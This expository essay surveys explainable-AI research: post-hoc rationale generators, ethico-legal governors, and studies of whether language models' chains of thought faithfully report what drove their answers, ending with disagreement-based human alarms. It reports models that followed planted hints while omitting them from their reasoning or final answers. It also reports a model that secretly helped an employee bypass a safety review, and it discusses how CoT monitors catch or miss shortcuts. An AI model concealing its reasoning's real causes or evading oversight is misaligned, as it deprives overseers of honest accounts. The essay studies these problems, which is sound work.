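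Experts may not notice how little a sentence depends on the photograph. Two experienced birdwatchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78. A version that was not given the photograph and produced the same sentence for every bird of a species came second, at 2.92.

A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), dealt with invented details by splitting each sentence into phrases and using a separately trained model to look for each phrase in the image. This can catch a false statement about the bird, but it cannot show that the classifier relied on the details a true statement describes.

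Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, did not pursue that second aim. They wanted an AI that plays the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a field of moving cars and floating logs, to talk about its moves as a person would. Twelve people thought aloud while playing, which produced 225 remarks paired with moves. The team used these to build a grammar that generates a suitable remark for any situation, and trained a translation network to produce the remark from the state of the game. The network matched the grammar 69% to 80% of the time, depending on how crowded the map was. Always using the most common type of remark would have matched at most 20% of the time. These figures measure agreement with what a person would probably say in that position, not with how the AI chose its moves.

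In a second study, 53 people watched three robots carry out identical actions. One gave rationales, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave rationales. "He felt like a friend rather than a robot," one of them wrote. Since the robots behaved identically, the extra satisfaction came from what it said. Ehsan and colleagues say that the rationales need not reflect how the agent decides, and that people who need accuracy may have to use other methods as well. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), the researchers later varied what the rationale network could see of the game to get different styles of rationale. The reason given for a move can therefore depend on the settings of a network that had no part in choosing the move.

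Among the developers of these systems, Kim and colleagues made the most serious attempt to connect the words to the decision. Their driving model's steering network assigns a weight to each of 240 regions of the camera image. In one version, the text generator had to use the same weights. In another, it had its own weights, but training penalised it for departing from the steering network's. A third version, included for comparison, had no link. In one clip, the steering network's weights were on a vehicle ahead, and the linked versions generated "because the car in front is moving slowly". The unlinked version missed the vehicle and generated "because it's turning to the right".

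Human judges rated the explanations correct in 66.0% of 250 clips for the version with the penalty, 62.4% for the version with shared weights and 64.0% for the version with no link. The best version beat the unlinked one by five clips. These ratings again measure plausibility, not faithfulness. *X-Blocks* (2026) describes the dataset from this project as a benchmark for explainable driving, so reasons written by onlookers are still used as a standard for explaining what a car does.

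### Searching rules for a reason

A learned module gives the kind of reason people tend to give, which the law may not accept. *Reasonable Machines* (Benzmüller and Lomfeld, 2020) proposes deriving the reasons from approved rules instead. An "ethico-legal governor" would surround the black box and keep it within safe limits, as a governor does for a steam engine. Regulators would write the relevant law and ethics in a formal language, typically a deontic logic (a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition). When the black box proposes an action, the governor searches for a chain of rules and facts that makes the action legitimate, and this chain is the justification. If the governor finds none, it can stop the action.

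*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces the idea of a governor to Ronald Arkin's earlier design for armed robots, which suppresses or changes a lethal action that the laws of war or the rules of engagement do not allow. Benzmüller and Lomfeld argue that such a component could take the place of transparency.

They start from the view in moral psychology that people usually act on intuition and find their reasons afterwards. They argue that legal systems cope with this because they can ignore what first prompted an act if the act and the reasons offered for it meet shared standards. They treat the output of a black box as an "AI intuition" and conclude that "transparency is not needed as long as the system generates post-hoc reasons". The governor may justify the action "with an alternative argument", so the reason it finds is not meant to describe how the network reached its decision.

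Benzmüller and Lomfeld still see some use for explanations, since knowing which details triggered a decision would make it easier to search for a justification. They also allow for a learned version, in which a second neural network supplies the reasons. Its workings would be hidden too, but they consider this less of a problem if the reasons consistently meet the standards. This proposal is weaker than using logic, where a person can follow every step. Somebody would have to check each of the network's reasons against the standards, and if a third network did the checking, there would be three black boxes.

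*Reasonable Machines* is a manifesto for a research programme. It lists seven modules for others to develop, including legal vocabularies and user studies, and reports no experiments.

### The lane merge under three rules

Suppose the car on the ramp has a governor with these rules, each of which overrides the one before:

1. The car must not enter the shoulder.
2. It may enter the shoulder if merging would put it less than two seconds ahead of another vehicle.
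3. It must not enter the shoulder if a person or vehicle is there.

On Monday the truck is six seconds behind. The steering network follows the tar seam and proposes steering right. The governor calculates that this would take the car onto the shoulder, which rule 1 forbids. Rule 2 does not change this, because the truck is too far back. The governor blocks the action and requests another, and the car merges left. The governor has prevented any harm, but nobody has learned about the tar seam's role in the error.

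On Tuesday the network follows the same seam and makes the same proposal, but this time the truck is one second behind. Rule 2 now permits the shoulder, and rule 3 does not apply because the shoulder is empty. The governor lets the car go right, and the display reads "Entering the shoulder because a truck is too close to merge safely." The explanation is true and the manoeuvre is correct, so an engineer who reads Tuesday's log will find nothing to fix, even though the network would have made the same proposal with no truck in sight.

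When a governor blocks an action a person has requested, it also has to tell her whether she can override the refusal. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes that a refusal on legal or ethical grounds should cite both the norm and its purpose. If she accepts liability, the user could override a refusal based on illegality or danger to herself, but not one based on danger to the surroundings. For example, the driver could insist on using an empty shoulder, but not one with a person standing on it.

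### What researchers have built since

Several groups have built parts of such a system, mostly for small or simulated settings. Neufeld and colleagues attached a "normative supervisor" to an AI that plays Pac-Man. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes how the supervisor gives the AI the norms that apply at each step, such as a ban on eating ghosts. The AI then picks a move that complies, or the least bad one if every move breaks a norm. The test covered 1,000 games. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) also used the supervisor during training and gave Pac-Man a duty of "benevolence". The researchers then had to spell out that eating a person is not benevolent, and what counts as eating a ghost.

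*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) builds on earlier work by Benzmüller and colleagues, who put a deontic logic into software that finds proofs. It adds Kant's categorical imperative as an axiom and checks whether the resulting conclusions match those philosophers would expect. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a running estimate of risk with a logical compliance check for robots that handle objects.

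In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can write a complete set of rules in advance, and they designed their governor to learn from correction. A moral module uses ranked reasons to decide which types of action are permissible. The black box chooses among them, a guard checks the specific action, and a human adviser gives feedback on mistakes.

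The main example is an AI therapist. A patient writes "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The only relevant rule protects private data, including the patient's location, so the system does nothing and could give privacy as a respectable justification. The adviser objects that the system should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the moral module adds a rule requiring this, which outranks the privacy rule. The patient then sends a similar message but asks the system not to intervene. The new rule requires reporting the risk, another requires following the patient's wishes, and neither outranks the other. Both courses count as permissible, so the choice goes back to the black box, the component the rules were meant to govern.

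Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one of them with a language model. They are still developing the full system and have not yet tested it with human overseers.

In law, the system most similar to the governor advises police forces on whether they may process or share personal data under the European Union's Law Enforcement Directive. Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-support system applied to Law*, encode each article as two tests, one for whether the article applies to a situation and one for whether the situation complies with it. An officer describes the case on a form, and the software runs the tests.

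Article 10, for example, covers sensitive data such as health records. It allows processing "only where strictly necessary", with safeguards, and only if the processing is authorised by law, protects someone's vital interests or uses data that the person concerned has made public. The word "only" implies that such processing is otherwise forbidden, so the researchers encode this unwritten prohibition as the default and mark the permission as an exception to it. If the officer's answers meet the article's conditions, the system reports that the processing is permitted and cites Article 10.

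If somebody forgot to mark the exception, the default would forbid the processing while Article 10 permitted it. The system would then report a contradiction, show the officer the conflicting rules and prompt them to choose which should prevail. It would add the answer as a temporary rule and refer the conflict to an expert, who can correct the rule base. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect most contradictions to come from encoding mistakes like this one, and few from the law itself. If no rule is satisfied, the software identifies the unmet conditions and prompts the officer for the missing facts.

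The system alerts the expert only when rules conflict. If a rule is encoded wrongly but no other rule contradicts it, the system will still give a confident answer with a citation. The officer also supplies the facts, and by ticking "strictly necessary" she may settle the hardest legal question before the system starts reasoning. So far the researchers have tested the system only as a proof of concept.

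In this legal system the rules produce the conclusion, so the cited article both explains and justifies it, much like MYCIN's answers. The rules of a governor on top of a steering network explain why the governor let an action through, but not why the network proposed it.

### Does a valid reason predict the next act?

Suppose the steering network ignores trucks and goes right whenever it sees a tar seam. A driver who believed Tuesday's justification will expect it to go right whenever a truck is close behind. There are four possible situations at the next merge:

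| Truck close behind | Tar seam | The driver expects | The network proposes | The three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right | Right | Allow it |
| No | Yes | Left | Right | Block it |
| Yes | No | Right | Left, in front of the truck | Allow it |
| No | No | Left | Left | Allow it |

The justification was valid on Tuesday, but it leads her to expect the wrong manoeuvre in two of the four situations. The governor protects her when there is a seam but no truck, but not when there is a truck but no seam, because the rules limit when the car may use the shoulder but not when it may merge. A justification is even less help in predicting behaviour where the rules allow several actions, as with the AI therapist, because the module could justify whichever action the black box chose.

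Tests on real driving models have found reasons that had little to do with the driving. Some newer models write out their reasoning before they plan a route, which should tie the reasoning to the plan more closely than a separate module would. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained such models on about 50,000 driving scenes. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning in the training data after it was shown the human driver's route and asked to explain it. Removing the reasoning from training barely changed the planning scores, but removing information about the car's own motion and its destination lowered them sharply. A model trained only on that information, without camera images or reasoning, planned at least as well as the full version. Song and colleagues warn that a plan that looks safe may be safe by coincidence.

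*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a more direct test on two driving models. The researchers inserted contradictory rationales into the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. As long as the models had the camera images or a record of the car's recent movement, they planned nearly identical routes each time. A supervisor reading that the car was about to brake would have learned nothing about whether it would. (Language models' accounts of their own answers raise the same doubt.)

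Defenders of justification modules can reply that compliance is what matters. If a governor checks every action before it happens, nobody needs to predict the network. The driver needs the car to stay clear of trucks and off the shoulder, whatever causes it to do so. The law often works in a similar way. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that giving reasons partly makes up for the fact that the public can't watch officials in real time, and that in American administrative law the legality of a decision depends on the reasons given for it.

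This is a good defence of a governor that can block actions. It is a much weaker defence of a module that only gives explanations, like the bird, Frogger and driving systems, which could not stop anything. The comparison with officials is also imperfect. People expect an official who gives a reason to apply it in the next similar case, and can object if she does not. The reason on Tuesday's display does not constrain the steering network. The rules alone constrain it, so the defence is only as strong as those rules and the facts they are applied to.

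An engineer could fill the gap shown in the table by adding a fourth rule, against merging less than two seconds ahead of another vehicle, but only after somebody had thought of it. Jahn and colleagues' human adviser can help find such gaps, but in their example the adviser steps in after the system has failed to respond to a patient in danger. Discovering a missing rule through a failure may be acceptable in a simulator, but not on a highway.

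Mistaken perception is harder to fix, because even a complete set of rules gives the wrong answer about a scene that the sensors have misread. If the governor gets the lane positions from the same network that mistook the tar seam for a lane marking, it will conclude on Monday that the car is staying in its lane. Rule 1 will not apply, and the governor will approve the manoeuvre with a logically valid proof. Arkin's governor for armed robots similarly depended on the assumption that the robot could tell combatants from civilians. Giving the governor its own sensors would help if they did not make the same mistake.

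*Mechanical Conscience* points out that governors also tend to judge one action or short plan at a time, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a system's behaviour departs from what is acceptable. Tuesday's manoeuvre was acceptable, so it would add nothing to the total. The proposals that the governor blocked are more revealing. If the log shows that the network proposed leaving the road at eleven merges in a month, an engineer has a reason to check what those ramps have in common.

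## Do language models' explanations report what drove their answers?

A language model can give reasons without a separate justification module, because the network that answers a question can also write about its answer. It may write a chain of thought before answering, or give reasons afterwards if a user asks. Either way, it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the network processes the text so far to choose each token.

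A chain of thought can affect the answer because the model can use what it has already written. For example, if it has written that one side of a triangle is 13 centimetres long, it can use that length to work out the perimeter. An explanation written after the answer cannot affect it. But the network does a vast number of calculations to choose each token, and only the token appears in the text, so the chain of thought may not show how the network reached its answer. Developers also often train models by rewarding correct answers, which does not directly reward accurate reasoning text.

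*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. Part of the network did something like looking up the sum of "a number near 36" and "a number near 60", while other parts did more exact addition. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. People explain addition that way, and the model learned to write from their texts.

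Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that this should be expected because a model has no access to the process that produces its answers and uses that same process to write its explanations. Its explanation of an answer would then be a guess, though possibly a good one.

### The hint test

To check whether a text mentions what caused an answer, a researcher has to know at least one cause in advance. The hint test solves this problem by planting one:

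1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (C)."
3. Keep the question only if the answer changes to C.
4. Read the text and check whether it credits the cue.

If the cue changes 40 answers out of 200, and 10 of those 40 texts credit it, the score is 25%. The other 160 questions do not count. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the definition in symbols, which amount to

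score = Σ 1[a ≠ h, a′ = h and E′ credits h] / Σ 1[a ≠ h and a′ = h]

Here h is the hinted option, a is the answer without the hint, and a′ and E′ are the answer and explanation with the hint. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

In an early test of this in 2023, described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for the wrong answers.

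Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether these chains of thought mention hints that changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. When the hint told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, with the rate falling by 44% for Claude and 32% for R1 relative to the easier set.

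Chen and colleagues also trained Claude, rewarding it for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. In Anthropic's example, the question is which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint. A doctor reading it would see a mistaken medical argument, with no sign that the conclusion came from the hint.

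### Reasoning text and final answers

Models differ widely on this test. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran it on 12 reasoning models with open weights, which anyone can download. The share of texts crediting the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did.

A companion paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compared the chain of thought with the final answer that a user reads. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. Young searched both texts for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized":

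| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answers would miss the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases, while someone who read the reasoning would miss it in about one in eight. The gap was largest for a few models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which followed a hint 819 times and mentioned one in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. The gap also varied with the type of hint. Models often cited the professor openly, but when the hint was an answer they had supposedly given earlier, they mentioned it only in the reasoning in 72.2% of cases.

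A word search is a crude measure because it misses paraphrases, and some of the search words, such as "source" and "evaluation", can appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Leaving something out of a short answer is also not necessarily concealment. Young suggests that the gap is a by-product of training that rewards only the answer. Whatever its cause, the gap matters to users because several leading companies show them only a summary of the reasoning.

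### Does the test measure the right thing?

The test works only when models follow the hints, and some often don't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of its hints more than 85% of the time unless the prompt encouraged it to use them. Newer models still follow some hints. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 questions that each model could usually answer correctly. Every model sometimes followed a simple, wrong hint without mentioning it. The rate, after subtracting how often the model chose the same option without a hint, ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI, which has since replaced GPT-5.5, released only summaries of its reasoning, so the full text may have mentioned some hints that the summaries left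 out.

Faithfulness scores also depend on the method used to judge the explanations. Suppose a model works through a question, reaches B, and adds that the professor agrees. One judge may decide that the explanation credits the hint, and another that it mentions the hint only as confirmation. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automated judging methods to the same cases, and the overall scores differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to a professor, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. It is therefore unsafe to compare Claude's 25% in one study with another model's 60% in a study that used a different judge.

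Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise the more basic objection that a text can leave out a hint and still be an accurate, if incomplete, account of the reasoning. When they took texts that had failed the hint test and replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so those texts had been contributing to the answers. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly suggests that a hint biases the reasoning as the model writes it, rather than the model deciding first and inventing reasons afterwards.

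Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer each question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. If a model follows the hint in n attempts and mentions it in c of them, that chance is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. With 2 mentions in 20 attempts, the chance is 10% for one text and 76% for ten. For hints from a professor, one small model came close to 90% with 16 texts. For hints in the form of metadata or black squares next to an option, extra attempts made little difference.

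This is good evidence that some omissions result from chance and selection. It is less helpful to a supervisor, who normally reads one text, not sixteen. If an account of the car's steering leaves out the tar seam, the driver is just as unprepared for the next merge, even if the account is merely incomplete.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues say that a chain of thought alone is not enough, and they set four conditions for a faithful one. Its steps must affect the answer, and the answer must depend on them rather than on some hidden factor. The text must include all the critical causes, although it need not report every calculation. The reasoning must also be sound by the standards of the task. In one of their examples, a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without noting the change, so anyone who followed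 the written steps would get a different perimeter.

Barez and colleagues worry about how people use chain of thought. In a sample of 1,000 papers involving chain of thought, which they classified using GPT-4o, 21.7% relied on it as an account of the model's reasoning. Among the 37 papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 38%. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign. If the chain of thought then reports no obstacles ahead, engineers may spend their time looking for the wrong fault. They still support using chain of thought for communication and monitoring, but want researchers to test its faithfulness before treating it as an explanation.

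In response to this criticism, METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that most safety work does not need complete faithfulness. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model does not need one to copy an answer from a hint, so we have little reason to expect the hint to appear there. But if using the hint takes several steps of working, the model has to write some of them down.

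METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models could not solve on their own and 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue was a note in a software log that gave the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002. The problems were not multiple choice, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues were too hard for the models to work out without writing down their reasoning. In 21,272 attempts with those clues, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

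METR's standard was looser than Anthropic's, because a text could pass by showing the working even if it gave a false source for it, such as a dream. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues. This might have made them mention the clues more often, although instructions to hide the reasoning made little difference.

METR then tested whether a reader could at least tell that something was wrong. It gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. The o3 detector identified 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It still caught about 99% when the clue was so easy that the model did not need to write about it. A chain of thought can therefore help detect a shortcut even when it explains the answer poorly. If shortcuts were rare, though, the detector's alarms would need a second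 check. If a model took a shortcut in one task out of every thousand, 100,000 tasks would produce about 99 correct alarms and 3,800 false ones.

Dhoot and Hao's results support METR's main point. When a hint required calculation, the rate at which models silently followed it was close to the rate without any hint, at most 5 percentage points above it. But models differ in which tasks they need to write out. Most could not multiply large numbers without writing out the steps, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could. As models improve, they may be able to do more without writing out their reasoning. So far they have often written it out even when they didn't need to, but nobody knows whether that will last.

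Even when the reasoning is on the page, a reader may not be able to tell which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by stopping a model there and letting it finish many times. A step's importance, or "advantage", is

A = Q − V

where V is the chance of reaching the original answer from the point just before the step, and Q is the chance once the step is in place. In one geometry solution, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake. The first check made no difference. The second, in similar words, found a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

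Language models acting as judges were poor at telling from the text which steps were important. Training them for the task helped a good deal with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. Du and colleagues also gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas from an online forum, with and without a cue suggesting the verdict. At least one step clearly changed the likely answer in 58% of the responses without the cue, but in only 15% of those with it.

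Barez and colleagues examine whether a model's written reasoning fully accounts for what caused its answer, while METR examines whether the reasoning reveals a particular kind of behaviour, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. How useful the reasoning is to a supervisor depends on what she is looking for. If a model needs to write in order to plan, a plan with many steps is likely to appear in its reasoning. But a model can favour a professor's opinion, or applicants with certain names, without writing out any steps, so the absence of such a preference from the text is weak evidence that it didn't affect the answer.

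### Explanations of ordinary behaviour

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might explain its everyday behaviour better or worse. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with this function:

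`randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min`

The model wrote that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually gives 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the system renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had apparently led the model to describe a range without following the arithmetic. In another case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review in secret, and the system traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

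A good explanation should help someone predict what an edit will do, so these experiments provide a practical test of explanations. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim, such as that renaming the inputs would change the model's description of the range. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by 15 or less. Opus judged the claims first from the conversation alone, and then with one of three interpretability tools, which describe a network's internal activity in words or as a list of concepts.

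None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other. One tool made the causal link explicit for only 0.6% of the true claims. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a secret or an unwanted behaviour into a model and then searched for it. The planted material stood out in those studies because nothing in the prompt accounted for it. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part.

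This result is evidence against supervisors relying on such tools to learn why a model did something, but it covers only three of them. The tools could only observe the network's activity, because altering it would have come close to running the experiment itself. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report more success with the narrower and easier task of flagging unfaithful reasoning without naming the cause it leaves out. Their method translates the activity in successive layers of the network into words as the model writes its reasoning, and a classifier uses those words to detect unfaithful texts.

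Models' explanations do carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had other models predict how a model would answer related questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

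Better models may explain their answers better, up to a point. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, and larger models succeeded more often. Mayne and colleagues found a similar improvement with size in one family of open models, but no clear trend among the leading companies' models.

### Training for faithful explanations

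An obvious remedy is to reward models for accurate explanations. Chen and colleagues first tried an indirect approach. They trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning. The share of hints it mentioned rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded faithfulness directly. The model earned a reward whenever its explanation mentioned an insertion in the question that had changed its answer, or left out one that had not. For example, asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, a model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention that word; if the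 answer stays the same, it should not.

The second half of that rule prevents a model from scoring 100%, as it could on the hint test, by mentioning every hint, including those it ignored. Cheah and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between an insertion's effect on the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that mentions everything scores 0. Training raised the scores of two small models from near 0 to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a type of question they had not seen in training.

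Models that were only taught which insertions had changed their answers learned to identify the influences when asked a yes-or-no question, but still did not mention them when explaining an answer. Even with the reward, learning to mention one kind of influence transferred poorly to other kinds. Training on random words helped one of the two models slightly with users' opinions, and training on opinions did not help with random words. This is a serious limit for supervision, because a supervisor most needs to hear about influences that nobody thought to include in the training.

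*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* describes a method that removes a hint from the prompt if the explanation does not credit it, without changing the model. This provably gives a perfect score on the hint test under certain assumptions, including that a second model always recognises whether the explanation credits the hint. The method works by changing the answer to fit the explanation, which could be useful when the hint should not have influenced the answer. However, it can remove only influences in the prompt, not a bias that the model acquired in training.

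Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of their editing experiments, which cover a wider range of causes than planted hints. The models learned to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the improvement carried over to prompts from new sources and to hint tests not used in training. Broad training data seem to matter, since another method that Karvonen and colleagues cite gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

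The trained models did not seem to be introspecting, though. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data, it predicted the first model's behaviour just as well as the first model did. Earlier studies of this question had mixed results, and this one used only two small models. If the result holds more widely, asking a model about itself has no advantage over asking another model trained on the same data.

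Supervisors usually want a model to name the cause unprompted, which is also harder than predicting the effect of a suggested edit. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations, which helped weaker models predict the results of edits but misled stronger ones. The explanations contained confident, specific statements about what would have changed the behaviour, and many were wrong.

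## How can disagreement between two systems call in a human?

Explanations of a black box are hard to check, but anyone can compare its output with that of another system. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proposes using that comparison to decide when a person should step in. A primary system makes the decisions. A secondary system, trained separately for the same task, receives the same input and gives its own answer. A simple program, the arbitrator, alerts a human supervisor if the two answers differ by more than a fixed threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but gives the supervisor more cases to review.

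The arbitrator needs only the two systems' outputs, so an outsider can build an alarm for a product whose maker keeps the software secret. Fridman and colleagues did this for a Tesla by reading the steering angle from the car's internal network. The alarm gives no explanation, so it cannot mislead the supervisor with a false one, but it also does not show her what is wrong.

### The ImageNet test

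Fridman and colleagues first tried the idea on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The primary system was the image classifier ResNet-50, and the secondary system was another classifier, VGG-16. The networks' top predictions differed on 11,645 images, or 23.3% of the test set. Nobody reviewed these images; the researchers assumed that a person would classify them all correctly.

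| | First guess wrong (top-1 error) | Right answer not in the first five guesses (top-5 error) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| Both networks combined, no human | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| Human checks a random 23.3% of images | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Human checks the disputed 23.3% | 10.7% | 2.8% |

The two rows with a human involve the same amount of work and a perfect reviewer, so the difference between them is due to which images the human checks. Checking the disputed images removes 14.5 percentage points of top-1 error, compared with 5.9 for checking random images. ResNet was wrong on 62% of the disputed images, compared with 25% of all images.

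The remaining 10.7% are images on which both networks made the same wrong guess, so no alarm sounded and even a perfect supervisor could not have corrected them. In the abstract of an earlier preprint, Fridman and colleagues nevertheless claimed that disagreement was sufficient to "arbitrarily improve" accuracy, given human supervision. They dropped "arbitrarily" from the abstract of the published 2019 version, and the ImageNet result supports the weaker claim.

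### When the human makes mistakes

If the person is wrong on a share h of the disputed images, the top-1 error becomes

total error = 10.7% + 23.3% × h

With h = 20%, the total error rate is 15.4%. The arrangement beats ResNet alone as long as h is below about 62%, ResNet's own error rate on the disputed images. That standard is easy to meet, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on h, and disputed images may be unusually hard for people too.

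A study of wildlife photographs suggests how large h can be. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether an animal was present in pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers get about 96% of such pictures right. The study used 80 pictures that an AI had left unclassified because its confidence was too low, and many of the animals in them were distant or camouflaged. With no information about the AI, participants were right only 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

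If people did as badly on the disputed ImageNet images, h would be about 40% and the total error about 20%. If the supervisor instead checked a random 23.3% of images and got 4% of them wrong, as the volunteers usually did, the total error would also be about 20%, so choosing the disputed images would have gained nothing. ImageNet photographs are mostly clearer than the volunteers' images, and people may find the disputed ones easier. But much of the reported advantage could depend on the assumption that the human makes no mistakes.

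The supervisor must also be free to reject both answers. The error rates in the table imply that ResNet was right on about 38% of the disputed images, VGG on about 21%, and neither on about 41%. A person who could only choose between the networks' first guesses, and picked the correct one whenever there was one, would still be wrong on that 41%. The total error would then be 20.2%, almost twice the reported figure.

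### The Autopilot test

The main experiment used the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car while a driver supervises. Fridman and colleagues had 420 hours of recordings from 16 cars with Autopilot engaged. They used these recordings to train a neural network to choose a steering angle based on how the view of the road had changed over the past second.

The network learned from Autopilot's steering, so it was less independent of Autopilot than the general scheme suggests. It would tend to disagree when Autopilot departed from its usual behavior. If Autopilot habitually followed tar seams, the network could have learned to follow them too, and the alarm would not go off.

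The disagreement score works as follows:

1. Limit each system's steering angle to 10 degrees either way and divide it by 10, so that it lies between −1 and 1.
2. Calculate the difference between the two numbers for each video frame, 30 times a second.
3. Add up the differences over one second, and report a disagreement if the total exceeds the threshold.

The best threshold was 10, which corresponds to an average gap of 3.3 degrees for a full second.

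To see whether high scores marked difficult moments, the researchers used 6,500 disengagements, in which either the driver took over or Autopilot gave up control. They counted the five seconds before each disengagement and the second after it as a disengagement period. They sampled one-second windows evenly from these periods and from the rest of the driving. The error rate, averaged over missed disengagements and false alarms, was 9.6%, which they report as 90.4% accuracy.

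The abstract describes the 90.4% differently, as the share of disengagements the system predicted among those that human annotators had labelled as challenging. That would measure how many difficult moments the alarm caught, but not how often it gave a false alarm. The body of the paper treats every disengagement as challenging and counts both misses and false alarms. Its description is the better guide to what the number means because it also sets out the calculation.

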